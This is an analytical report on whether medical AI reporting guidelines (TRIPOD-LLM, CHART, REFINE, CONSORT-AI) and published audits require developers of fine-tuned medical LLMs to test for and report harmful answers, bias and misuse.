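Item 7a comes closest to addressing clinical harm. It asks for measures of the quality of generated text, such as the presence and type of errors compared with a gold standard (a reference answer). A team could comply by separating harmless errors from dangerous ones, but it could also comply by sorting them into factual and grammatical errors instead. *TRIPOD-LLM 진술문*, a Korean summary of the guideline's explanatory document, suggests automatic scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, along with user surveys and expert ratings. The three automatic scores measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference text. An answer that differed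 from the reference only in recommending 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg would match it almost perfectly. Gallifant and colleagues themselves warn that such scores may miss invented facts and omissions.

Item 18, the closest TRIPOD-LLM comes to a before-and-after test, calls for the results of any "updating", including the model's performance afterwards. The Korean summary counts fine-tuning as an update and says authors should describe the change in performance. On that reading, a team that fine-tunes a chat assistant should report results for both versions. But authors choose which aspects of performance to measure, so reporting a rise in exam accuracy would satisfy the item. The NYUTron example also marks item 18 "not applicable", although its developers fine-tuned the model. Presumably they saw fine-tuning as part of building NYUTron and not as a later change to it, and a team that makes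 a medical model from a chat assistant could argue the same.

TRIPOD-LLM gives more attention to bias than to harm. Item 19a calls for an interpretation of the results, "including issues of fairness", and item 19b calls for a discussion of how the study's limitations affect "any biases", which could simply mean flaws in the study's design. Both items apply to every study, but they concern the discussion section, where authors comment on results they have already reported. Other items cover whether authors cleaned their data in the same way for different social groups and what kinds of patients the records came from, but none covers whether the model's answers differ between groups. A single sentence calling for more research on fairness would satisfy 19a, although Gallifant and colleagues write that the checklist ensures attention to bias and fairness "at every stage of the model's life cycle".

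### A fully compliant paper with no safety test

In a hypothetical example, a team fine-tunes a freely available chat assistant on 50,000 medical questions with written answers. The team tests the model only on multiple-choice licensing questions, where its accuracy rises from 62% to 70%.

The team begins by choosing a research design. The guideline's definition of "de novo LLM development" includes "significantly fine-tuning existing base models" but doesn't define "significantly". Elsewhere, the same paper lists fine-tuning under new methods. Items 6b and 11 apply to both designs, so the inconsistency doesn't matter here. Because the team also scores its model, it should probably select evaluation as well. The definition of evaluation refers to testing an "existing" LLM, so this is somewhat uncertain, but the NYUTron example selects both development and evaluation.

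The choice of task matters more. The team trained its model to write paragraphs of medical advice but tested it only on a multiple-choice exam. The guideline places multiple-choice question answering under classification, so item 7a does not apply to the study.

With these choices, 44 of the 49 lines apply, though several of those matter only to studies that used patient records or human annotators. The five that drop out concern summarization, the study protocol, registration, patient involvement and, in 7a, the quality of generated text. (The NYUTron example gives page numbers for 7a although its tasks are classification and forecasting, so even the guideline's authors did not apply the codes strictly. If the invented team did the same, it could enter its exam accuracy.)

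| Item | What the team must report | An answer that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Name, version and last training date of the model | The chat assistant's name and version, and the date of the fine-tuning |
| 6b | Training, fine-tuning, and the strategy and goals of alignment | A reference for the assistant's original alignment, and a statement that the team added none |
| 7b | Relevance of the measurements to the intended use | "Licensing exams test knowledge that clinicians need" |
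| 11 | Instructions, data, interface and people used for evaluation | The exam prompt, and a statement that a script marked the answers |
| 17 | Performance on measures chosen in advance, in human evaluation, or both | 70% accuracy |
| 18 | Results of any updating | A rise from 62% to 70% |
| 19a | Interpretation, including fairness | "Future work should examine fairness" |
| 19b | Limitations | "Exam questions may not reflect clinical practice" |

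The team could follow TRIPOD-LLM without reporting how often the model gives dangerous advice, whether it still declines to explain a lethal overdose, or whether its advice on pain changes with the patient's ethnicity. It would not have to report how the original assistant did on these tests either. To satisfy Item 17, the team must report performance on measures chosen in advance, in human evaluation, or both, so exam accuracy alone would be enough. Even if the team also tried 20 harmful requests and the model complied with all of them, it could probably leave out that result, because no item specifically requires it. An honest team would mention it anyway, probably under limitations.

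Item 7b is the most useful item for a peer reviewer. If the paper describes the model as an adviser for patients, a truthful answer to 7b is that an exam score is weak evidence of how safely it would advise them. A persistent reviewer could press the authors on that point. But 7b appears only if the authors select one of the evaluation designs, and they can satisfy it with an explanation, without further testing.

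A paper that complied fully would still help readers, because it would identify the exact assistant the team started from and its description of the training data might show whether the data contained any refusals. Outside researchers could use this information to run the before-and-after test themselves if they had the fine-tuned model. The checklist covers the availability of the study's data and code, but not of the model's weights.

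### Updates since January 2025

Gallifant and colleagues planned to have an expert panel review the guideline every three months. The panel would consider new research and public comments, then decide whether to keep, modify, merge, split or retire each item. Members of the public can recommend new items, but the list of possible decisions doesn't include adding one. The team would announce each new version on its website, through the EQUATOR Network and by email to journal editors. It asked authors to cite the version they used.

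There is little sign of a second version of TRIPOD-LLM. In March 2026, the opening page of its website linked to the January 2025 paper by Gallifant and colleagues and showed no version number. In April 2026, the EQUATOR Network's *Blog Archives*, which list TRIPOD extensions, had only the original entry. In July 2026, the EQUATOR record for the guideline was still dated 10 January 2025. The panel should have met about seven times by December 2026. It may have met and changed nothing, which its rules allow, or the team may have edited items on the website without announcing a new version.

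*The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, a checklist completed for a 2026 radiology paper, lists only consistency, relevance and accuracy under item 7a, while the published table adds the presence and type of errors. The radiology authors used the guideline's official fillable form, so they don't seem to have picked up an outdated copy by accident. A Korean translation of the blank form, titled *TRIPOD-LLM 진술문*, also leaves out errors. The form probably preserves the wording of an earlier draft, perhaps the preprint. In the published version of 7a, a stray "and" just before the phrase about errors suggests that the phrase was added late. Authors who download the form without reading the table in the paper would therefore miss the checklist's only mention of errors in generated text.

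### Should a reporting guideline prescribe tests?

Gallifant and colleagues describe TRIPOD-LLM as a guideline for complete and transparent reporting. It "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate LLMs", and it is not a tool for judging a study's quality. On this view, anyone who criticises it for lacking a misuse test has misunderstood its purpose.

One reason to accept this defence is the range of studies the guideline covers. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (2026), which followed TRIPOD-LLM, describes a model trained on 4,321 records to help reviewers judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. Requiring a misuse test of every fine-tuned model would waste this team's time. But the panel already uses the guideline's modules to vary which items apply by task, so it could apply a safety item only to models that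 converse with patients or clinicians.

A better reason is that the methods are unsettled. Gallifant and colleagues call the choice of measures for generated text an open question, and a checklist that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date. A panel that surveyed 26 people would also have had little authority to set safety standards for a whole field. Still, the checklist could name a type of result without naming a test, as it already does in item 7a, which mentions accuracy but lets authors choose the exam.

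The argument against this defence is that a checklist influences which tests authors run, whatever its writers intend. Gallifant and colleagues encourage journals to enforce TRIPOD-LLM during submission and peer review. They also want funders to require grant applications to include a plan for reporting under it, so researchers would read the checklist before choosing their tests. And they believe it "can and should inform" the work of laboratories that certify clinical AI. If all this happened, many researchers would reasonably think the checklist describes a good study and assume that anything missing from it was optional.

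There is little direct evidence that this happens. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026) says TRIPOD-LLM "ensured a structured protocol", which suggests that its authors used the guideline to plan their study as well as to write it up. But this is a single remark about transparency and structure, not the choice of tests. A stronger study would compare teams that planned their work with the checklist against teams that first saw it when they submitted their papers.

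*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025), a systematic review, used TRIPOD-LLM to grade the reporting of the studies it included, and found that few addressed fairness or bias. The reviewers could notice this because the checklist includes an item on fairness. It has no item on misuse, so a reviewer who works through it item by item would not record that a paper leaves the subject out.

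TRIPOD-LLM doesn't prevent safety testing. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (2026) followed it while testing whether four LLMs noticed when patients with kidney disease were missing a protective drug. The researchers wrote 100 invented cases and submitted each one to each model three times, for 1,200 answers. But they had set out to study safety, so they didn't need the checklist to prompt them. A prompt would matter more to a developer who was thinking only about exam scores.

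The defence is persuasive against making tests compulsory, but it is a poor reason to leave out a request for disclosure, which is the purpose of a reporting guideline. For studies in healthcare settings, TRIPOD-LLM already tells authors to give their registration details or state that they did not register the study, and to describe any patient involvement or state that there was none. It does not require registration or patient involvement. TRIPOD-LLM could treat safety testing the same way, with a line such as "Report any tests of harmful answers, refusals or misuse, before and after fine-tuning, or state that you ran none."

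The line might not lead to many new tests, because some authors would just write "we ran none." But they would need only one sentence to answer it, and systematic reviewers could directly count the teams that ran no tests.

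## What CHART, REFINE and CONSORT-AI ask about harmful output

Three other reporting guidelines come closer than TRIPOD-LLM to covering whether a medical model gives harmful answers. CHART has an item on harmful, biased or misleading responses, and REFINE has one on safety testing. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers running randomised trials should report any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. But researchers can satisfy all three guidelines without looking very hard for harm, and none calls for a before-and-after test.

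### CHART and studies of health advice

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) was published on 1 August 2025, in six journals at once according to the EQUATOR Network. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) applies it to any research on how well chatbots summarise health evidence or give clinical advice. Huo and colleagues' review of 137 such studies supplied 120 candidate items. The Collaborative then invited 1,043 people to rate them, and 531 completed both rounds of rating. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, settled on 12 items with 39 subitems. TRIPOD-LLM's survey had 26 respondents, so CHART's developers had a better claim to represent the field.

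Under CHART items 3 and 4, authors should identify the model they evaluated. They should give the name and version of the model and chatbot, with the date of release or last update (3a), and state whether it was a base model, a novel base model, a tuned model or a fine-tuned model (4a). They should cite a source that identifies a base model (4b), or describe the data and parameters of any other kind (4c).

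CHART's glossary gives "base model" yet another meaning, "a preexisting generative AI model", which covers both a raw pretrained model and ChatGPT. A fine-tuned model is a base model altered by algorithmic tuning, such as reinforcement learning, while a tuned model is one altered by other means, such as retrieval. Readers can therefore learn from the answer to 4a whether anyone fine-tuned the model, but not whether it already had safety training that fine-tuning could weaken.

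The starting model might even go unnamed. The hypothetical team that fine-tuned a chat assistant on 50,000 medical questions could give its own model's name under 3a, write "fine-tuned" under 4a and describe the questions under 4c. Whether it must also name the assistant depends on 4b, which applies "if a base model is used". Read generously, that includes every fine-tuned model, but read literally, it includes only studies that tested a base model without fine-tuning it, because 4c covers the rest. Most teams would probably name the assistant anyway, since readers would want to know.

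### What counts as complying with item 10c

Item 10c is the one that concerns harm. It reads, in full, "Report the evaluation for potentially harmful, biased, or misleading responses."

Item 10c is worded as if an evaluation took place. CHART qualifies some other items with "as applicable", including the one on patients' privacy, but not 10c. Authors complete the checklist by entering the page on which they reported each item, so a team that never looked for harmful answers has no page to enter. The Collaborative describes CHART as a reporting guideline and not a tool for appraising studies, but 10c comes closer to requiring a test than anything in TRIPOD-LLM.

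The requirement is easy to meet, however, because the glossary defines "prompt" and "response" but not "harmful". A paper could comply by stating that two surgeons read the answers and found nothing dangerous, without explaining what they would have counted as dangerous or whether they considered what the answers left out.

The "or" in 10c is also a problem, because a team that checked its chatbot's answers only for factual mistakes could argue that it had evaluated them for misleading responses. A systematic reviewer who saw a page number beside 10c would then know that the team had looked for something, but not whether it had looked for harm or bias. The JAMA review by Bedi and colleagues has the same problem because it puts fairness, bias and toxicity under one label.

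In practice, item 10c doesn't cover misuse. It concerns the chatbot's responses, which depend on what the researchers asked. If every prompt is an honest question from a patient, even careful rating of the answers won't show whether the model would help someone planning a poisoning. CHART has authors publish their prompts and describe where they came from, but it doesn't suggest including any with a harmful purpose.

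The Collaborative put its rationale for each item in a companion article in the BMJ. In the main paper's discussion of patient safety, it attributes harmful and misleading output to biased training data, and proposes that developers share their code and data so that others can find the bias. Sharing would help with some problems, but it wouldn't reveal much about a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, because the medical questions used to fine-tune it could look entirely harmless.

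Items 5b and 6d are plainer than 10c but may do more for safety. Researchers provide their prompts under 5b and every response the chatbot gave under 6d. Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 40 questions about type 1 diabetes, and two doctors find that four answers depart from a treatment guideline. Under 10b, the researchers state how those four differ. Three might leave out when to seek urgent help, and one might contain advice to stop taking insulin altogether. Even if the paper's entry for 10c were useless, any reader with the 40 answers could find the one about insulin and judge it.

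Item 12e may help in a similar way. It has authors state where readers can get the study's data, code and model parameters, including the weights. Outside researchers need the weights to run a before-and-after test that the authors skipped, and TRIPOD-LLM's checklist doesn't cover the weights.

### Where CHART drops the question

CHART's shorter checklist for abstracts omits items 10b, on the nature of the errors, and 10c. An abstract that follows the checklist reports how closely the chatbot's answers matched the reference standard, but it can leave out whether any were dangerous.

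Abstracts are short, so the panel had to drop something. But the abstract list keeps the items on how many people worked on the prompts and on the city and country where the researchers queried the chatbot. A clinician skimming abstracts would probably need a count of harmful answers more than the city. A review that counted safety tests mostly from abstracts, as the one by Bedi and colleagues did, would also miss many evaluations of harm, even in papers that follow CHART.

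CHART also excludes randomised trials and prospective cohort studies, the designs that follow people over time and can record what happens to them. The Collaborative plans extensions for other designs. In the meantime, it encourages authors to use CHART alongside the guideline for their own design, such as CONSORT for trials. A trial team can therefore choose to answer item 10c, or cite the exclusion if it does not.

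It is less clear whether CHART applies to papers in which developers introduce new medical models. Its items on novel and fine-tuned models suggest that the panel had developers in mind, but in the typical study CHART describes, investigators question a chatbot through a chat window. Developers who tested their model only on multiple-choice exams could argue that CHART doesn't apply to them because they didn't evaluate any advice.

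### REFINE and its item on safety testing

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* appeared online in *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology* on 26 February 2026. It covers medical research with LLMs and other foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that may also read images. The checklist has 44 items in six sections. A panel of 54 people from 16 countries voted on the items in two rounds. Radiology-driven AI accounted for 68% of the expertise in the group that developed the checklist, which may explain why many of its examples involve scans.

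REFINE uses stronger language on safety than CHART, and its description of training is more exact. Under item 1.3, authors state whether they trained a new model or post-trained an existing one, where post-training means everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning and alignment. If they updated the model's weights, they give the method, the size of the dataset and settings such as the number of training steps. They also state at which stage they used any clinical data. Item 1.1 covers the model's name, developer, version and release date. Together, these items should usually let a reader work out which chat assistant the team started from, although neither explicitly requires authors to name it.

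REFINE's developers seem to have known why the starting point matters for safety. They write that models with similar names can differ in their "safety alignment layers", among other things. The references they cite for this include *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and a 2025 paper by Fraser and colleagues on the same problem. But they use this research only to argue for describing models precisely, and REFINE has no item that requires authors to check whether their own fine-tuning compromised safety.

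The nearest item is 5.8, on comparing versions of a model. Its example is Meta's Llama-3.1-8b v1.0 and v1.1. Authors need to report such comparisons only "if such evaluations were performed or relevant to the study period". A chat assistant and the medical model made from it might count as two versions, but the item concerns performance, so a team could satisfy it with two exam scores, as it could TRIPOD-LLM's item on updating.

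### Bias, errors and misuse in REFINE

Item 5.4 covers bias. Authors report how the model performed in subgroups they chose in advance, such as age groups, sexes, diseases, hospitals or types of scan, and describe any differences. This is stricter than TRIPOD-LLM's call to discuss fairness, because authors need results to meet it. But they still choose the subgroups, and ethnicity isn't among the examples, so a radiology team could satisfy the item by comparing only CT scans with MRI scans.

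A gap between subgroups can also be hard to interpret. If a model does worse on patients over 80, it may be biased against them, or their cases may be harder. A bias test would separate these explanations by varying only the description of the patient, but Item 5.4 doesn't require one.

Under item 5.5, authors explain how they found and classified the model's errors, give examples, and report rates of errors such as invented statements, factual mistakes and omissions. The item doesn't cover how severe the errors are. An omission rate of 10% could come mostly from leaving out follow-up appointments or mostly from leaving out antibiotics.

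Item 6.4 explicitly mentions misuse, unlike TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Under this item, authors state the model's limitations, list clinical situations in which nobody should use it, and "identify foreseeable risks of misuse". Its examples are situations to avoid, such as making high-risk decisions without human oversight, or using the model on kinds of scans or patients that it doesn't support. Misuse here seems to mean a well-meaning doctor using the tool for the wrong job. It could also cover a user who wants help with a poisoning, and careful authors might mention one. Either way, authors can satisfy 6.4 by describing the risks they foresee, without testing the model on any harmful requests.

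Item 6.5 has the most direct wording on harm in any of these guidelines. Under it, authors report the procedures they used "to identify and manage harmful, clinically unsafe, or medically inaccurate outputs". They describe any safety testing before deployment, such as screening for harmful recommendations or toxic responses, and any monitoring while people used the model.

It also covers only procedures. A team could write that it screened 500 answers for harmful recommendations and never mention that it found 30. Those 30 might appear in the error rates under item 5.5, but only if the team's categories covered them. By contrast, CHART's item 10c is one of the items for the results section, where readers would expect to see an evaluation's findings.

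### How authors can answer "No" or "N/A"

Authors answer each REFINE item with "Yes", "Partial", "No" or "N/A". "No" means the paper doesn't report the item, and authors aren't asked for a reason. REFINE's journal paper describes the "N/A" option as one of the checklist's strengths, a "deliberate filtering mechanism" that lets investigators exclude items without lowering their completion score.

The hypothetical team could use that filter to its advantage. It would answer "Yes" to 1.3, because it can describe its fine-tuning in detail. It could mark 5.4 "N/A", arguing that exam questions don't come from groups of patients. It would write under 6.4 that nobody should rely on the model without a doctor. It could argue that 6.5, which covers testing "before deployment", doesn't apply to a research model it has no plans to deploy, even if it had put the weights online for anyone to download.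 The online form would then apparently show a nearly complete checklist, even though nobody had tested the model for harm.

REFINE mandates very little, because authors may answer "No" on its checklist. Yet the paper describes it as "mandating" reports on safety protocols and "requiring authors to report monitoring for misuse". The developers acknowledge that they did no formal pilot with outside users, so there is no evidence yet of how authors will interpret "N/A". They plan to re-evaluate the items every two years.

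Still, a "No" is more useful than no answer. The online form exports its answers as a spreadsheet for use in systematic reviews, so a reviewer could collect the completed forms and count how many had "No" beside 6.5. That is close to the count that reviews of medical LLMs have been unable to produce. But "No" means "not reported", so the count would not separate teams that ran no safety test from teams that ran one and left out the result.

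As with TRIPOD-LLM, adding an item for authors to state that they ran no test would help readers tell papers that didn't test from papers that tested but didn't report it. REFINE already has a similar item for sharing, under which authors who don't share their code, data or weights say so and explain why (item 1.7).

### CONSORT-AI and the analysis of errors

CONSORT-AI already has such a rule. It adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to receive an intervention or not. It dates from September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its developers searched the US trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI, seven of which had published results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* notes that most applications at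 the time detected disease, diagnosed it or sorted patients by urgency.

Item 19 of CONSORT-AI has two parts. Under the first, which comes from CONSORT, authors should report all important harms or unintended effects in each group of the trial. Under the second, which was added for AI, they should describe the results of any analysis of "performance errors" and how they identified the errors. If they neither planned nor did such an analysis, they should explain why.

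The first part gives trials an advantage over every other kind of study in this report. Doctors who rate a chatbot's answers estimate what would happen if someone followed the advice. In a trial, people may follow it, and the researchers can compare their injuries with those of people who never used the chatbot.

That advantage depends on the size and setting of the trial. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 reports of such trials, all but one of which tested an LLM. The median number of participants was 100. In a trial of that size with two equal groups, about 50 people would have used the AI. If each had one consultation, and 5 in every 1,000 consultations contained a severe error, there would be about a 78% chance (0.995^50) that no one encountered a severe error. In 17 of the 74 reports, participants worked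 through written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real encounters with patients, so those trials had little chance of recording an injury.

The second part of item 19 is therefore important because it can pick up errors that happened not to hurt anyone. Its weakness is the definition of a performance error, which the glossary describes as a case in which the AI "fails to perform as expected". The glossary leaves investigators to specify what counts, preferably based on earlier evidence. Its suggested examples range from small decreases in accuracy to wrong predictions or no output at all.

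For a program that looks for polyps in colonoscopy videos, a missed polyp is an obvious error. Investigators have a much wider choice of what to count as an error with a chatbot. In a hypothetical trial, 200 patients ask a chatbot about their recovery from surgery, and the investigators define an error as a failure to answer within 30 seconds. They find and report three such failures. The chatbot also tells four patients to double their dose of blood thinner, but all four ignore the advice. The trial records no harm because no one was hurt, and it doesn't count the four answers as errors because they arrived within 30 seconds. Its report can therefore comply with item 19 without mentioning them.

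A good peer reviewer would object to that definition and could cite the paper's explanation of item 19, which warns that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee and could have "catastrophic consequences" at scale. The explanation also says that reports of errors should help readers decide for whom the system is safe. The paper describes safety as a recurrent focus of the panel's discussions, but the panel was thinking about systems whose output is a diagnosis or a probability. Leaving the details of the definition to investigators was reasonable for those systems, but it leaves too much open for a system that generates free text.

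The definition could count good behaviour as an error. A chatbot that declines to explain a lethal dose produces no useful output, so a trial that counts every non-answer as an error would include the refusal. Developers who wanted to lower the error rate would then have a reason to train the chatbot to refuse less often.

CONSORT-AI has no item on bias, but its discussion suggests that investigators explore whether error rates differ between population groups. CONSORT itself covers the results of subgroup analyses, but only if the researchers did them.

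CONSORT-AI offers little on fine-tuning. Item 5(i) asks authors to state which version of the algorithm they used. The accompanying explanation adds that they should say whether earlier studies tested the same version and, where relevant, what changed between versions. This is useful if a hospital tests one version of a chatbot and a later trial uses another, but it asks authors only to describe the change, not to test its effects. CONSORT-AI does warn in its discussion that even small software changes could seriously affect safety.

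### Whether anyone has updated CONSORT-AI

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* replaced the 2010 version on which CONSORT-AI was built and moved harms from item 19 to item 27. Authors who use the new list alongside CONSORT-AI have to match up two sets of item numbers. The statement also warns that reporting guidelines lose their value unless they are revised in light of new evidence.

CONSORT-AI does not seem to have had such a revision. In August 2026, the EQUATOR Network's index of *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* listed no new CONSORT-AI and no guideline for trials of generative AI, though a team could be working on one without having registered it there. In October 2026, Ko and colleagues still judged trials against the 2020 version, which they described as drafted for conventional AI. They called for an extension tailored to generative models, which suggests that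 none existed.

They also list details that CONSORT-AI omits, including the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer places ahead of each user's message. This omission affects safety as well as reproducibility, because developers can use the system prompt to tell a chatbot to send anyone with chest pain to an emergency department or to decline questions about overdoses. Two trials that report the model version, as item 5(i) requires, could therefore list the same model and version but have tested chatbots with different safety rules.

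### Before the trial: SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI

SPIRIT-AI, set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, is the companion to CONSORT-AI for protocols, which are researchers' plans for a trial. It adds 15 items to the standard protocol guideline. It applies CONSORT-AI's rule on errors to the planned analysis and, like CONSORT-AI, leaves open what counts as an error.

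The rule may have more force in a protocol than in a finished paper, because funders, regulators and research ethics committees review protocols before a trial starts. An ethics committee that dislikes the explanation could, for instance, refuse to let a trial of a patient chatbot begin until the researchers agreed to count dangerous answers as errors. A journal that receives the same explanation after the trial can only reject the paper.

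*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes DECIDE-AI as focused on early-stage prediction models before deployment, including how to document updates to them. By that description, DECIDE-AI would rarely apply to a chat assistant fine-tuned to answer patients' questions.

### The guidelines side by side

The developers of these guidelines encourage authors to combine them. REFINE's journal paper suggests that a randomised trial of an LLM use CONSORT-AI for the trial design and REFINE for the model. Choosing among the guidelines is confusing enough that four of CHART's developers wrote a separate guide, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*.

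A trial report that followed CONSORT-AI, REFINE and CHART together would be far more informative than one that followed only one of them. It would cover injuries to participants, an analysis of errors, an evaluation of harmful answers and the model's performance in different groups. It might still not cover whether the model complied with harmful requests, or whether it did so more often than the assistant it was built from.

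Most papers that introduce a medical model don't describe a trial, so CONSORT-AI doesn't apply to them. Their authors will typically choose between TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE, or possibly CHART if they tested the model's advice. Unless a journal specifies which to use, authors who would rather not discuss safety testing can choose TRIPOD-LLM and still follow it fully.

The table below compares the four guidelines on five questions. "Implied" means that no item directly requires the answer, but a reader could probably work it out from other items.

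| Guideline | Must authors name the starting model? | Must they report harmful output? | Must they report bias? | Must they consider misuse? | Must they run a before-and-after test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (January 2025) | Yes | No, only errors in generated text for some tasks | Only a discussion of fairness | No | No, though they report results after any "updating" |
| CHART (August 2025) | Implied (4a to 4c) | Yes (10c), but not in the abstract | Yes, in the same item as harm (10c) | No | No |
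| REFINE (February 2026) | Implied (1.1, 1.3) | Safety procedures (6.5) and error rates (5.5), with "No" and "N/A" allowed | Results by subgroup (5.4), with "No" and "N/A" allowed | A description of foreseeable risks (6.4), with "No" and "N/A" allowed | No, though they report version comparisons if they made any (5.8) |
| CONSORT-AI (September 2020) | No, only the version tested (5(i)) | Harms to participants, and an analysis of errors or a reason for its absence (19) | No, only encouragement in the discussion | No | No |

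## Audits of whether published studies follow the guidelines

In an audit of reporting, reviewers read a set of published papers and mark which items on a guideline's checklist each paper covers. Researchers have audited trials against CONSORT-AI several times and studies of LLMs against parts of TRIPOD-LLM, but nobody seems to have audited studies against CHART. Most trials of medical AI don't adequately describe the system's errors, and most studies of LLMs omit details that other researchers would need to repeat the work. None of the auditors counted how many studies tested for harm.

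### Error analysis in trials

Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, audited 19 published trials and 21 trial protocols. They checked the trials against the 14 AI-specific items in CONSORT-AI and the protocols against the 15 in SPIRIT-AI, marking each item "yes" or "no". The trials adequately reported 65% of the items and the protocols 68%. Every trial report stated what the AI was for, but only two (11%) met CONSORT-AI item 19, on performance errors. Five protocols (24%) met the matching item in SPIRIT-AI.

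The protocol figure is arguably more worrying. Of the 21 protocols, 16 contained neither a plan to analyse errors nor an explanation for not having one, even though one sentence of explanation would have met the item. These protocols give little sign that ethics committees or funders insisted on an analysis, but a committee may have seen more detail than the team later published.

Ko and colleagues found that 27 of the 74 reports of generative AI trials they examined (36.5%) met item 19. They broke each item into questions and counted it as reported only if the paper met the requirements of every question. For item 19, a team that had analysed errors had to describe how it found them, report the cases, discuss their implications and set out ways to reduce the risk. A team that had not analysed errors had to explain why.

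The 27 may therefore include some trials that gave an explanation but no analysis. Other trials may have analysed errors but counted only as partial because they missed one of the four requirements. So the number of LLM trials that looked for errors could be lower or higher than 27.

Two earlier audits covered trials of all kinds of AI, mostly from before ChatGPT. In one, 38 of 41 trials (93%) had no analysis of performance errors. The other covered 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared, and relatively few reported such an analysis.

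| Trials audited | Items scored | Overall result | Met item 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 trials of machine learning | 11 AI-specific items | No trial met every item | 3 (7%) |
| 65 trials of AI | All 51 items, 14 of them AI-specific | Median of 90% | Relatively few |
| 19 trials in primary care (Zhong and colleagues) | 14 AI-specific items | 65% of items | 2 (11%) |
| 74 reports of generative AI trials (Ko and colleagues) | 14 AI-specific items | 49% of applicable items | 27 (36.5%) |

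The audit with the strictest scoring unexpectedly has the highest rate for item 19. Teams that test LLMs may be more used to discussing invented facts and other errors, or more of them may have explained why they did no analysis. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since 19 trials is a small sample and the 95% confidence interval around the 11% runs from 1% to 33%. Well over half of the trials in the three audits that give a figure for item 19 failed to meet it.

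### Why the overall scores disagree

The overall scores range from 49% to 90%. The newest audit has the lowest score, but the audits measured different things, so this doesn't mean reporting has got worse.

One difference between the audits is which items they counted. Of the 51 items behind the 90% figure, 37 come from the ordinary CONSORT checklist, which researchers have had many years to get used to. These items cover matters such as how the researchers randomised participants. On the 14 AI-specific items alone, the median for the same 65 trials was 86%.

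The scoring rules account for much of the rest. The auditors of the 65 trials counted an item as met if it didn't apply to a trial, whereas Ko and colleagues left such items out of the calculation. They also gave no credit for partly reported items, which lowers the score of any item with several parts. Only 12% of the reports they audited fully described how the researchers obtained and selected the AI's input, but the average for that item was 46% when Ko and colleagues recalculated with partial credit.

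Suppose a trial report says that two nurses read every chatbot transcript, found 12 dangerous answers and discussed what could have happened to the patients, but proposes no way to prevent such answers. Zhong and colleagues would probably mark item 19 "yes". Ko and colleagues would mark the item as partially reported and leave it out of the 36.5%, even though the nurses had done the most useful part of the work.

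All 19 primary care trials described how the researchers integrated the AI into the trial setting, but only 28% of the generative AI reports did so in full. The rate was lowest among trials that used an unmodified commercial product, at 5 of 37 (13.5%). Ko and colleagues suggest that investigators may think a tool as familiar as ChatGPT doesn't need this description.

Scores also depend on who assigns them. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested six LLMs on 41 trials that an earlier team had audited, asking each model to judge which items each trial met. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the earlier team on 86.5% of items. This figure measures agreement between the model and the human auditors, not how often the trials followed the guidelines.

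The researchers also rated the trials themselves, and their agreement with the earlier team had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. Two competent teams using the same checklist on the same papers can therefore still disagree on a fair number of items.

All six models did poorly on the item about performance errors, possibly because of a mistake in its wording. The version printed in the paper is missing its negatives, so it requires authors to justify an analysis they did rather than one they omitted. If the prompts contained the same mistake, the models were judging the wrong thing. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better, but anyone automating these audits should check this item by hand.

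### Injuries and other adverse events

No review of LLM trials seems to have counted how many trials reported adverse events, which are bad outcomes during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. Zhong et al. and Ko et al. scored only the AI-specific items, so they skipped the ordinary CONSORT item on harms to participants. The team that audited the 65 earlier trials did score that item and described the reporting as suboptimal.

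*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a review designed to fill this gap. The team planned to record the frequency and severity of AI errors and adverse events in randomised trials, and how researchers analysed the errors, including whether they looked at subgroups of patients. They registered the review in February 2023 and began collecting data in April 2024, but do not appear to have published any results as of December 2026. Their impression from preliminary searches, reported in the protocol, was that trial reports often don't mention adverse events at all.

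*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of 11 studies that isn't specific to LLMs, provides the closest available count. Two of the studies had planned, structured monitoring of adverse events, mainly through patient reports of side effects or questionnaires. A third reported harms without having planned to. The researchers in these three studies attributed no severe events to the AI. This is mildly reassuring about those three systems, but the other eight studies provide no evidence either way.

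Three of the 11 studies reported errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as poor images and software glitches. Cases where a doctor noticed and ignored wrong advice would be more informative, but no study reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the AI's recommendations.

Ko and colleagues audited 74 reports of LLM trials, 38 of which had patients or other laypeople as the main users. Only six of those 38 (16%) fully reported how the AI's answers fed into decisions, including what instructions people received for interpreting them, whereas all 23 reports with clinicians as the intended users did. This gap matters most when the users are patients, because a patient might take a dangerous dose that a doctor might recognise and disregard.

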